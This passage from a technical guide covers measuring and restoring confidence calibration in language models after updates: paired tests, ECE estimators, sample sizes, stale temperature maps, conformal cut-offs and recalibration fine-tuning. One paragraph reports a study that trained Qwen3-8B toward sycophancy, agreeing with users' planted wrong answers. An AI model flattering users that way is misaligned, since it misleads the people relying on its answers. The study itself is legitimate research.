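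This is greater than 0.4 only when p is above 0.7, so a model that maximized the payoff would decline whenever its chance of being right was below 70%. The payoffs didn't reward accurate confidence statements and existed only as text in the prompt, yet they were associated with better calibration. The prompt also listed principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Zong and colleagues removed each part in turn and measured GPT-5 mini on PopQA:

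| Prompt | Questions answered | ECE, answered questions | ECE, including forced guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 56% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Without principles | 68% | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The last column is the fairer comparison because it covers every question. The column for answered questions mixes changes in confidence with changes in which questions the model answered. In a separate comparison, all three models tested also had a lower overall ECE with the full prompt than with a baseline that used only stated confidence. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, overall ECE was 0.332 with the full prompt and 0.389 with the baseline.

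Adding or replacing worked examples also calls for a check. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's tests, the choice between raw and rescaled probabilities changed ECE by an average of 0.247 when the prompt contained examples and 0.085 when it put the instruction first. Examples also affected how often the program could read the model's stated confidence. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions with up to ten options, the program found a number in 28.6% of Mistral-7B's replies when the prompt contained examples and in 99.6% when it put the instruction first.

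A new answer format can change the answer, its token probability and the grading at once. Asking for reasoning first adds text before the answer, much as a higher reasoning-effort setting can. Multiple-choice answers may be less sensitive to the rest of the prompt than free text. Kim and Kang compared two prompts that both asked for only a letter. Switching between them changed the difference in ECE between stated and token confidence by at most 0.057 for four of their five models, but for Qwen3.5-9B it changed by 0.148 on one dataset and 0.343 on the other. The shared letter-only format probably explains part of the smaller effect in the other four models.

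Karmakar and Chatterjee found all five of their main models heavily overconfident on MMLU-Pro, whether the models gave their confidence as a decimal or a percentage. Switching between the two scales changed the size of the overconfidence by less than 10 points for four of the models. For the fifth, Llama 3.2 3B, it fell from 60 points to 32, but the 32 comes from only one prompt because too many replies to the others lacked a readable number. Kim and Kang had a similar problem when they asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. They could keep only 26% of Llama 3 8B's replies because it so often left out the required "Probability:" label.

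Connecting a model to documents or web search also calls for a check, because retrieved text can change both its answers and its confidence. Kale asked four commercial models 783 questions about past facts, with and without web search:

| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | ECE without search | ECE with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
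| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 0.08 | 0.21 |

With search, accuracy rose and reported calibration worsened for every model. The figures don't support Kale's explanation that overconfidence made calibration worse. GPT-5 was right 90.7% of the time with search, so even if it had always stated 100% confidence, its ECE would have been only 0.093. The reported figure is 0.17. The other three models' reported ECEs are also too high for overconfidence alone. Either the models gave many right answers with low confidence, or the accuracy and calibration figures cover different sets of answers. The results are a good reason to recheck calibration after adding search, but they don't establish whether confidence will rise or fall.

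Such a check should group answers by how many searches the model ran. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 89.1% of the time when it didn't search, 84.3% after one search and 52.2% after two, probably because it searched again mainly when the first search had failed. If it stated the same confidence in all three cases, that confidence could match its overall accuracy and still be far too high for the answers it gave after two searches.

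## Comparing calibration before and after an update

An evaluator can measure how an update affected calibration by giving the old and new versions the same labelled questions. The difficult parts are telling a real change from noise and making sure only the update differs between the two runs.

### Running the test

The test has five steps:

1. Freeze the questions, reference answers, prompt, decoding settings, grader and method of reading confidence. If the update is a prompt edit, freeze everything else.
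2. Run both versions on every question and save the full outputs.
3. For each question, record each version's confidence and whether its answer was right.
4. Calculate the changes in average confidence, in accuracy and in the gap between them, with an interval for each.
5. Do the same for each task separately, and compare confidence with accuracy in each confidence range.

An audit set is a fixed set of labelled questions that an evaluator reruns after every update. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for testing text classifiers, stores its test set with a hash, a short code calculated from the contents, so that any later edit can be detected. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning such a set whenever the model version or the prompt template changes.

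Saved outputs are useful because the old version may become unavailable. During work on *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of models that grade essays, a provider cut off the researchers' access to Claude Sonnet 4.

The decoding settings should match real use. Some evaluators lower the temperature to make answers less random, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against this because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. Asking each question several times and averaging the results is safer. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5.

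Evaluators should also test calibration in every reasoning setting that users get, because an update could change it in one setting and not another. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found this kind of difference when measuring safety, not calibration. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked unchanged until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew.

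Kaplan also runs a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. The difference should be close to zero, and its size shows how much apparent change comes from randomness alone.

### Change in confidence minus change in accuracy

The gap is average confidence minus accuracy, so

change in gap = change in average confidence − change in accuracy.

On Zhang and colleagues' chemistry questions, the gap rose by 0.098, from 0.096 for GPT-5.2 to 0.194 for GPT-5.4. A rise can be an improvement if the old version was underconfident, so the evaluator should report both versions' gaps, including their signs.

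The same subtraction works for a single question. Score a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0, and let

d = (new confidence − old confidence) − (new score − old score).

For each question, d is the change in confidence minus the change in correctness, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. If confidence rises from 0.7 to 0.9 while the answer goes from right to wrong, d is 0.2 + 1 = 1.2. The average of d over all n questions is the change in the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. Its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by √n, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the average.

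ECE needs a different method, the bootstrap, because it isn't an average over questions. The evaluator draws a sample of n questions at random from the audit set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference in ECE. After a few thousand samples, the middle 95% of the differences gives the interval. Each sample must keep both versions' answers to a question together, as *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) does when it compares models.

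Related questions, such as several about one passage, must also stay together during resampling, because they carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, can resample whole groups of related questions.

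Overall figures can hide errors that offset each other. Suppose half the questions are about billing and half are about technical faults. A model gives every answer 80% confidence and gets 80% right on both topics. After an update, its confidence is still 80%, but its accuracy is 70% on billing and 90% on faults. Overall accuracy, average confidence and ECE are unchanged, yet the model is now overconfident by 10 points on billing. Kaplan had a similar result in a preliminary run, where the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change even though two had shifted.

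The evaluator should also report calibration separately for each confidence range, because a model can become overconfident above 90% and underconfident below 60% while the average gap between confidence and accuracy stays at zero. The evaluator should group each version's answers by that version's own confidence, since acceptance thresholds are applied to that number. Testing more groups increases the expected number of false alarms. If nothing has changed, testing 20 groups at the 5% significance level will still flag one on average. A stricter significance level reduces false alarms, but each group then needs more questions to detect a real change.

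### How noise inflates ECE

A perfectly calibrated model almost never has a measured ECE of zero. Suppose it gives 200 answers with confidence close to 80%, and the evaluator sorts them into ten equal bins. Each bin has 20 answers. On average 16 are right, but some bins will have 14 and others 18. For a bin of m answers with a true accuracy of p, the average size of the resulting gap is approximately

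√(2/π) × √(p(1 − p)/m) = 0.80 × √(0.16/20) ≈ 0.07.

ECE ignores the signs of the gaps, so they can't cancel, and the expected ECE is about 7 percentage points. With 2,000 answers, it is still about 2 points. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) likewise reports ECEs well above zero in a million simulated 200-answer tests of a perfectly calibrated image classifier.

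Subtracting one version's ECE from the other's doesn't reliably remove this bias, because the bias depends on accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) shows, for a variant of ECE that squares the gaps, that the bias shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. In the example with 200 answers, raising accuracy from 80% to 90% lowers the expected ECE from 7 points to 5, even though both versions are perfectly calibrated.

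Noise can also hide a real loss of calibration. Suppose an update raises every confidence from 80% to 85% without changing any answers. The true calibration error rises from 0 to 5 points, but with 200 answers the measured ECE rises on average only from about 7 to 8. With 2,000 answers it rises from about 2 to 5, which is much closer to the truth. The average gap between confidence and accuracy avoids this problem because it keeps the signs, so random errors tend to cancel.

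### Corrected and smoothed estimates

Using fewer bins reduces noise but lets more real errors cancel inside each bin. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that, sampling noise aside, the binned calibration error is never higher than the true error. In one of its image tests, the true error was at least twice the 15-bin estimate. Several estimators address the noise, the cancellation, or both.

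A debiased estimator subtracts the error expected from sampling noise. For squared gaps, the correction in a bin of m answers with measured accuracy a is a(1 − a)/(m − 1). Suppose 14 of 20 answers given with 80% confidence are right. The squared gap is 0.1² = 0.010 and the correction is 0.7 × 0.3/19 = 0.011, so the correction removes the whole gap. A 10-point gap is about what noise alone would produce in a bin this small. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes a similar correction for ordinary ECE. This correction treats the measured accuracy in each bin as the true one, calculates how much random variation around it would raise ECE, and subtracts that amount.

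Roelofs and colleagues propose ECE-sweep, which chooses the number of bins from the data. It puts the same number of answers in each bin and keeps adding bins until accuracy no longer rises steadily with confidence. In their tests, ECE-sweep did better than the debiased estimator for miscalibrated models but worse for perfectly calibrated ones. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep for all its measurements of language models.

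SmoothECE replaces bins with a weighted average over nearby confidence values, so small changes in confidence can't push answers across a bin edge. SmoothECE normally sets the width of the averaging window equal to the score (*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, 2025). Two versions with different scores therefore get different amounts of smoothing. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) fixes the width at 0.05 to make its results comparable with earlier work, and a fixed width is also sensible for comparing two versions.

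*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates calibration error without bins. It fits a recalibration map on some of the answers and tests it on the rest. Each held-out answer contributes its confidence minus its score if the map lowers the confidence, and its score minus its confidence if the map raises it. If the model is calibrated, these contributions average out to zero, so noise doesn't inflate the estimate. If the map sometimes moves confidences in the wrong direction, the estimate is too low on average. The estimate can also be split into overconfidence and underconfidence, which is useful when the direction of change matters.

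None of these methods removes the random variation between samples, so the difference between versions still needs an uncertainty interval. The comparison must also use the same estimator and settings for both versions.

### How many questions the test needs

Suppose the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in the gap with a two-sided 5% test. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that confidence is constant, so that the whole change comes from accuracy, which is near 80%. The variance of a right-or-wrong score is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If each version gets a separate sample of questions, the number per version is

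(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.16)/0.05² ≈ 1,000.

With paired questions, only those that change between right and wrong contribute to the difference. If 10% of them change, the score moves by +1 or −1 on those and by 0 on the rest. The variance of the difference is 0.10 − 0.05² = 0.0975, and the number needed is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0975/0.05² ≈ 310.

The evaluator needs 310 labelled questions instead of 2,000 because both versions answer the same ones. Pairing helps because most hard questions are hard for both versions, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison in general because it gives a more precise result from the same data.

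The saving depends on how many answers change. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares successive releases of small open models. By their figures, about 8% of answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, changed between right and wrong from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. On MMLU-Pro, about 26% changed, although accuracy rose by only 2 points. Qwen3 got 365 MMLU-Pro questions wrong that Qwen2.5 had got right, and it corrected a somewhat larger number of Qwen2.5's errors. A paired test would need about 240 questions at the GSM8K rate of change and 820 at the MMLU-Pro rate.

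Changes in confidence increase the number of questions needed, but often not by much. If each question's confidence also shifts at random with a standard deviation of 10 points, unrelated to the changes in correctness, the number rises from 310 to about 340. An evaluator who wants the same precision for each of five tasks needs about 310 questions per task. These figures apply to the average gap, and changes in ECE need a separate calculation, for instance by simulation.

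### Why "no significant change" isn't enough

A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no change, but they may also be compatible with a large one. Suppose both versions answer 400 questions with the same confidence. After the update, 24 answers have gone from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy has risen by 2 points. The 95% interval runs from −1.1 to +5.1 points. It includes zero, so the change isn't significant, but a rise of 5 points is still possible. With fewer questions the interval would be wider, so almost any update would pass a small enough test.

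*norregel* (2026), a benchmark of figures in Norwegian law, reports an inconclusive result well. It found no significant difference between questions in the two written standards of Norwegian and called the test inconclusive. It also reported that, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, an exploratory interval ruled out a disadvantage of more than 5.7 points for questions in Nynorsk, the less common standard.

In a non-inferiority test, the evaluator sets a margin, the largest acceptable deterioration, before seeing the results. The test starts from the assumption that the new version is worse by at least that margin, and the update passes only if the evaluator can reject this assumption. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out this procedure for comparing a new prediction model with an old one on the same data. The update passes if the one-sided 95% upper bound on the change is below the margin. In the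 example with 400 questions, the upper bound is 2 + 1.645 × 1.58 = 4.6 points, so the update passes with a margin of 5 points and fails with a margin of 3.

Failing the test doesn't prove that the update did harm, since the test may have had too few questions. If the update has no net effect but flips 10% of answers, the test needs about 250 questions for an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin, and about 1,550 with a 2-point margin.

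The evaluator should base the margin on the consequences of an error. If a program accepts 10,000 answers a week, a 3-point rise in the gap between their average confidence and their accuracy means 300 more wrong answers a week than their confidence would suggest. When underconfidence also causes problems, the evaluator can set a margin on each side and require the whole interval to fall between them, which makes it an equivalence test.

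Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, gives a real example of an inconclusive comparison. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Sahoo used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to agree with planted wrong answers, with an extra reward for confident wording, and then tested its token confidence on 1,000 MMLU questions:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval for ECE |
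|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 |
| Trained to agree | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 |

ECE rose by 0.006, with p = 0.38. (The p = 0.41 in the abstract is for a comparison with a neutrally fine-tuned model.) Sahoo acknowledges that the effect isn't significant but describes it as consistent degradation in one direction. That description is too strong for a difference this small, especially with one training run per method. Resampling questions shows how precisely the test measured these particular weights, but another run of the same training might produce a different change.

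The rise in ECE may come from the slight drop in accuracy rather than from higher confidence. If both models were overconfident in every bin, their average confidence would equal accuracy plus ECE, which is 0.653 for the original model and 0.652 for the trained one. Average confidence would then have barely changed.

The result doesn't show that calibration held either. Sahoo gives no interval for the difference, but the two separate intervals imply a standard error of about 0.019 if the answers are treated as independent. The upper bound is then 0.006 + 1.645 × 0.019, or about 0.037. On this rough calculation, the trained model would have passed with a margin of 0.05 and failed with one of 0.02. Sahoo states no margin, and anyone choosing one after seeing the result could decide whether the model passes.

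Both models answered the same questions, so a paired analysis would probably have narrowed the interval. The published p-value is close to what a one-sided, unpaired test would give, so the analysis may not have used the pairing. An unpaired test would need more than 70,000 questions per model to reliably detect a rise of 0.006.

### What spoils the comparison

Audit questions can leak into the training data, and the new version may then answer them correctly and confidently from memory. Suppose it is right on 75% of new questions with an average confidence of 85%, so it is overconfident by 10 points. If 30% of the audit set has leaked, and the model gets all of those questions right with 99% confidence, its audit accuracy is 82.5% and its average confidence is 89.2%, so the measured gap is only 6.7 points. A milder form of leakage occurs when developers use the audit set to choose between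 checkpoints, because the chosen checkpoint will tend to do better on those questions than on new ones.

Changing the grader can shift measured calibration even when the answers stay the same, as Kim and Kang's stricter grading did. This is a particular risk when another language model does the grading. *LLM Judges as Raters* examined five version updates to grading models. All five changed how severely the model graded, and none passed a test of whether the old and new versions agreed equally well with human graders.

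The effect also depends on the grading prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) asked models to judge whether documents were relevant to a search and compared the results with human judgements. With one prompt, Llama 3.1 got 6.7% of the judgements wrong that Llama 3 had got right. With a second prompt, the corresponding share was much higher for nearly all the model families tested.

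If the grader has to change, the evaluator can use the new one to regrade the saved answers of both versions. Kaplan argues that a grader's errors largely cancel in a comparison if the same grader is used for both versions. They don't cancel if the grader treats the versions differently, for instance by failing correct answers that are longer than usual when only the new version writes long answers. A person should therefore check a sample of each version's grades, especially where the grades differ.

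An audit set can also stop resembling real use. Suppose a model's gap is zero on billing questions and 10 points on legal ones. An audit set with 20% legal questions gives an overall gap of 2 points, but if legal questions now make up 60% of the traffic, the gap in use is 6 points. The evaluator can correct for this by weighting each kind of question by its current share of the traffic, but only for the kinds that the set contains.

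### Adding fresh questions

A fixed set of questions lets the evaluator compare many versions on the same ones, but the questions become outdated and may leak into training data. Fresh questions from recent use avoid both problems, but they change from one test to the next. Running the old and new versions on both sets gives the evaluator the benefits of each, and the old version's results help to explain any difference in results between the sets.

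Suppose the new version's gap is zero on the fixed set and 8 points on the fresh one. If the old version has the same gaps, the fresh questions are probably harder or of a different kind, and the update didn't cause the difference. If the old version's gap is zero on both sets, the update has probably made the model more overconfident on current questions, and leakage may be masking the change on the fixed set. Inspecting the questions can help distinguish leakage from a change that affects only newer kinds of question.

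Measuring the change in the average gap requires labels only for the fresh questions that the two versions answer differently. Where the answers match, accuracy is unchanged whether they are right or wrong, and the change in confidence can be measured without labels. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, uses this principle to test accuracy, drawing fresh traffic for each update. In simulated audits of harmless updates to classifiers, where the two versions disagreed on 1% to 20% of inputs, the test needed a median of 70 labels to reach a verdict, compared with 2,098 when inputs were labelled at random.

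Balachandran extends the method to scores that change smoothly with a model's output, such as the Brier score. For a content filter that outputs a probability of harm, the squared error changes by at most twice the change in that probability. If the average change in probability is below 0.01, the evaluator knows without any labels that the Brier score can't worsen by more than 0.02. ECE and the breakdown by confidence range still need labels for answers on which the versions agree, because those labels are needed to check whether the confidence was right.

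## Why old corrections fail on a new model, and how to restore calibration

When an update has damaged calibration, the easiest repair is usually a recalibration map, which corrects the confidence without changing the model. Many operators already have a map fitted to the previous version. But that map is based on how often that version was right at each level of confidence, so it can be wrong for the next version, even if the next version gives better answers.

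### How the maps work

Temperature scaling divides the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities, by one number, T. A T above 1 lowers the confidence in the top option, and a T below 1 raises it. Raising each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1 has the same effect, so an operator who has the probabilities doesn't need the logits. Operators usually choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on a set of labelled answers. Scaling never changes which option ranks first, so accuracy stays the same.

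With two options, a confidence of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. A temperature of 1.5 reduces the odds to 19^(1/1.5), or about 7.1 to 1, which is a confidence of 0.877.

Logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b:

log(corrected odds) = a × log(raw odds) + b.

With two options, temperature scaling is logistic scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. Logistic scaling needs only a confidence and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer, so it also works when the model states its confidence as a percentage.

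Histogram binning sorts labelled answers into groups by confidence and replaces each confidence with its group's accuracy. Isotonic regression is similar, but its corrected confidence never falls as the raw confidence rises. If three neighbouring groups of equal size, in order of rising confidence, have accuracies of 70%, 85% and 80%, it merges the last two and gives both 82.5%. Both methods can correct more complicated patterns of error than temperature scaling can, but they need more labels.

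In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) compared the maps on Laya, a small model that chooses from a list of options instead of writing text. Their 1,065 questions were mostly support tickets and similar items that a language model had written and labelled. They divided the questions into four groups by type and number of options, fitted a map to each group, and tested it on questions left out of the fit. Without correction, ECE averaged 0.143 over the four groups.

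| Map | Labels per group needed to cut this ECE by at least 35% | Average ECE with all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 10 | 0.078 |
| Logistic (Platt) | 20 | 0.046 |
| Histogram | 40 | 0.076 |
| Isotonic | 80 | 0.074 |

Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it needs few labels and improves little with more. More flexible maps can fit noise. In one random split, isotonic regression had an ECE of zero on the answers used to fit it and 0.108 on the rest, so an operator should always test a map on questions that weren't used to fit it.

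### An old temperature on a new model

Suppose a model is right 87.7% of the time on a certain kind of yes-or-no question. Its raw confidence on these questions is 0.95, and dividing the log odds by a temperature of 1.5 corrects it to 0.877. An update then raises the raw confidence to 0.988 without changing any answers. The old temperature now lowers the confidence only to 0.95, which is again about 7 points too high. The right temperature is now about 2.25, which is the log odds of the new raw confidence (4.41) divided by the log odds of the model's accuracy (1.96).

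If a program sends every answer with confidence below 0.9 to a person, that person checked all of these answers before the update, but now the program accepts them all without review. Out of 1,000 such answers, 123 are wrong, while a confidence of 0.95 implies only 50. Nothing crashes, and an accuracy test won't reveal the problem because accuracy hasn't changed.

An old correction can also make confidence scores worse after an update that improved calibration. If the new version's raw confidence is already correct, the old temperature lowers the score of an answer with a 93% chance of being right from 0.93 to 0.85, and the program sends it to a person unnecessarily.

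The other maps fail for the same reason. Suppose the old model was right on 88% of answers with raw confidence above 0.95, so a histogram map assigns each a corrected confidence of 0.88. The update then moves an equal number of other answers, of which 70% are right, into the same range. Accuracy in that range drops to 79%, but the map still assigns 0.88.

Khan and Misri examined 30 fine-tuned versions of Laya and fitted a temperature for each, on top of any correction its software already applied. On questions with three to five options, the released English model needed a temperature of 0.75, which raises confidence. All 30 fine-tuned versions needed temperatures between 1.03 and 2.08, which lower it, so the released model's correction would have moved every one of them in the wrong direction. On questions with 11 or more options, the released model needed a temperature between about 2.2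 and 4.2, depending on how the fit handled probabilities rounded to zero, while the fine-tuned versions needed almost no correction.

A map can also become outdated when the inputs change but the weights don't. Khan and Misri fitted a histogram map on normal text and then converted the questions to upper case. The released model's accuracy fell from 68% to 50%, and its average ECE rose from 0.170 to 0.260. The old map lowered this ECE to 0.169, and a map fitted on the upper-case text lowered it to 0.116. The old map therefore achieved 63% of the new map's reduction (0.091 of 0.144). For a fine-tuned version, average ECE on upper-case text was 0.202 without a map, 0.160 with the old map and 0.091 with the new one, so the old map achieved 38% of the reduction.

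These are synthetic questions with machine-made labels, and Laya is not a chat model, so the percentages won't carry over. The general problem was known before today's language models. Khan and Misri cite a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues for the finding that calibration measured on one kind of input may not hold on another.

### Why conformal guarantees need new data too

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%, however badly calibrated the model is. The common version works as follows:

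1. Run the model on 99 labelled questions and give each a score of 1 minus the probability of the right option.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, say 0.80.
3. For a new question, return every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.80 = 0.20.

If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. There is therefore a 90% chance that its score is among the 90 smallest, in which case the returned set contains the right option.

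After an update, 99 of the scores come from the old model and one comes from the new model, so the ranks are no longer equally likely. Suppose there are two options and the update multiplies all log odds by 1.5, as in the temperature example. A right answer that used to get a probability of 0.25 now gets 0.16, which is below the old cut-off of 0.20, so the set omits it. If such cases are common, the sets contain the right answer less than 90% of the time, although the software still reports a 90% guarantee.

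To restore the guarantee, the operator runs the new version on labelled questions and calculates a new cut-off. The operator can reuse the old questions and reference answers if they still resemble current use and the developer hasn't trained the new version on them. The guaranteed 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 questions, the true rate varies around 90% from one cut-off to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

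### Refitting the map

To refit a calibration map, the operator runs the new version on labelled questions, grades its answers, fits the map on some of them and tests it on the rest. If each question has a fixed reference answer, a program can grade the answers and the operator needs no new labels. Free-form answers need grading again wherever the new version has changed them.

Applying one correction to all questions can make calibration worse. Laya was overconfident by 22 points on questions with 11 or more options and underconfident by 5 points on those with three to five. A single temperature for all questions raised overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173 because the groups needed opposite corrections. A separate temperature for each group lowered it to 0.039. The benefit was smaller on question sets left out of the fitting. When Khan and Misri fitted the temperatures on six of their seven question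 sets and tested them on the seventh, ECE averaged over groups fell from 0.143 to 0.099. Splitting the questions at random instead gave 0.073. ECE rose on two of the seven sets when they were left out.

A refit also changes how many answers an acceptance threshold lets through and how many of those are wrong. With the original confidences, a threshold of 0.9 accepted 34.0% of Laya's answers, and 16.0% of those were wrong. After the refit, the same threshold accepted 29.0%, and 5.8% of those were wrong. The operator should therefore use labelled answers to choose the threshold again after every refit.

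In some cases, new thresholds can replace the map. Khan and Misri looked for the lowest threshold that would keep errors among accepted answers to about 10%. With a single threshold, they could accept 6.9% of answers using the original confidences and 46.3% using the refitted ones. With a separate threshold for each group, they could accept 45.4% without the map, so most of the gain came from treating the groups separately. None of these options reliably kept the error rate at or below 10% on new questions.

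Software can also silently change a correction. Laya's settings file contained a temperature of 0.1006 for questions with many options, but the program doesn't allow values below 0.5, so it used 0.5. An operator should therefore check the confidences that the finished system returns as well as its settings.

No recalibration map can separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same confidence. If an update has made the model's confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, the operator needs a different confidence signal or a retrained model.

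### Borrowing confidence from the base model

Some operators have plenty of questions but few labels, for example in medicine, where labelling requires experts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use a base model in place of labels, because base models tend to be better calibrated. Their method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), has three steps:

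1. Run the tuned model and a base model on unlabelled questions.
2. Keep only the questions on which both choose the same answer.
3. Find the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's, as measured by KL divergence.

When the base and tuned models choose the same answer, they are right or wrong together, so the base model's confidence can replace the missing labels. When they disagree, the base model's confidence is in a different answer. Suppose a question has two options, and the tuned model gives B a probability of 0.9 while the base model gives it 0.4. No temperature can bring the tuned model's probability for B below 0.5, so the closest match is an infinite temperature, which gives both options 0.5. Fitting the temperature on many such questions makes it too high and leaves the tuned model underconfident.

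Luo and colleagues compared DACA with ordinary temperature scaling on the 57 subjects of MMLU, fitting a separate temperature for each subject:

| Tuned model | ECE before | DACA, no labels | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

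DACA did about as well as temperature scaling fitted with labels. However, each subject had few labelled questions for fitting, so the comparison doesn't show that DACA would match temperature scaling with plenty of labels.

DACA can use a base model other than the tuned model's own predecessor, so it can be applied to commercial models whose base versions aren't public. With Gemma 3 12B as the base model, it lowered GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070. The operator still needs the commercial model's token probabilities. For free-form answers, Luo and colleagues used P(True) as the confidence, and Qwen2.5 32B's ECE fell from 0.310 to 0.052 on questions about common misconceptions.

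The method works only if the base model is calibrated on the questions where the two models agree, and an operator can't verify that without labels. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, so the base model may be underconfident on those questions even if it is calibrated overall. The tuned model is probably less accurate on the questions where the two disagree, and those questions aren't used to fit the temperature. These errors have opposite effects and may partly cancel, but even a small labelled sample would be a useful check.

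### Fine-tuning for calibration

A developer who controls the weights can train the model further to restore calibration. Xiao and colleagues, who attributed the overconfidence of preference-trained models to preference collapse, proposed two ways to do this. One, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains the model to predict the correct option's letter on labelled questions. It closely resembles the task SFT that lowered calibration error in *Know When You're Wrong*.

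The regularized version, RCFT, also trains the model to predict the text of the questions, which is meant to strengthen its knowledge of the subject. In each round, RCFT groups the training questions by the model's confidence and calculates each group's accuracy. To control overconfidence, it then penalizes the squared difference between the model's probabilities and targets based on that accuracy.

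Xiao and colleagues trained four models on 3,000 general, medical and science questions. They tested the models on 2,000 other questions from the same collections and on ARC-Challenge, which they had left out of training. Each cell below gives the ECE on the 2,000 questions, then on ARC-Challenge.

| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195, 0.121 | 0.113, 0.068 | 0.024, 0.069 | 0.090, 0.081 |
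| Vicuna 7B | 0.142, 0.085 | 0.060, 0.022 | 0.038, 0.033 | 0.047, 0.067 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156, 0.133 | 0.067, 0.116 | 0.054, 0.023 | 0.099, 0.078 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201, 0.132 | 0.080, 0.099 | 0.065, 0.042 | 0.098, 0.073 |

CFT had the lowest ECE on the familiar collections for every model, and accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points. On ARC-Challenge, it clearly beat temperature scaling for two models but did slightly worse for the other two. Temperature scaling also beat CFT on the familiar collections when the score covered the probabilities of all the options, not only the chosen one. A developer should try temperature scaling first, because it takes far less compute and can't change the model's answers.

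RCFT raised accuracy much more on the familiar collections, from 62% to 83% for the Llama model. On ARC-Challenge, its accuracy was about the same as CFT's, so most of the gain may be specific to those collections.

Xiao and colleagues explain the difference between the two versions with a theory of two regimes, separated by the highest accuracy a given architecture can reach with an ECE of zero. Models below that accuracy are in the "calibratable" regime and can in principle become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, while models above it are in the "non-calibratable" regime, where some calibration error is unavoidable. The researchers place preference-trained models in the first regime and believe that RCFT moves them into the second, which is why it needs a penalty.

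Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to calculate the boundary for a real model, which makes the theory hard to apply. The second regime is also hard to reconcile with recalibration maps. A map that replaces every confidence with the model's overall accuracy brings ordinary ECE to zero without changing any answers, so high accuracy doesn't by itself rule out a low ECE. The regimes are better understood as describing what fine-tuning tends to do.

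### Changing the preference reward

Developers who train with reinforcement learning can change the reward to cover confidence as well as the answer. Leng and colleagues found that reward models give higher scores to confident replies, and tested two such changes to PPO.

PPO-M retrains the reward model on pairs of better and worse replies, with a random high or low confidence score added to each reply. This training makes the reward model give the better reply a higher reward when its confidence score is high, and the worse reply a higher reward when its score is low. PPO then runs as usual, with an instruction to state confidence added to some prompts.

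PPO-C keeps the old reward model but hides the confidence score from it. If r is the reward for the bare reply, m a running average of recent rewards and s the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the new reward is

r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5).

When the model states 90% confidence, a reply that scores 1 above the average gains 0.8, and one that scores 1 below it loses 0.8.

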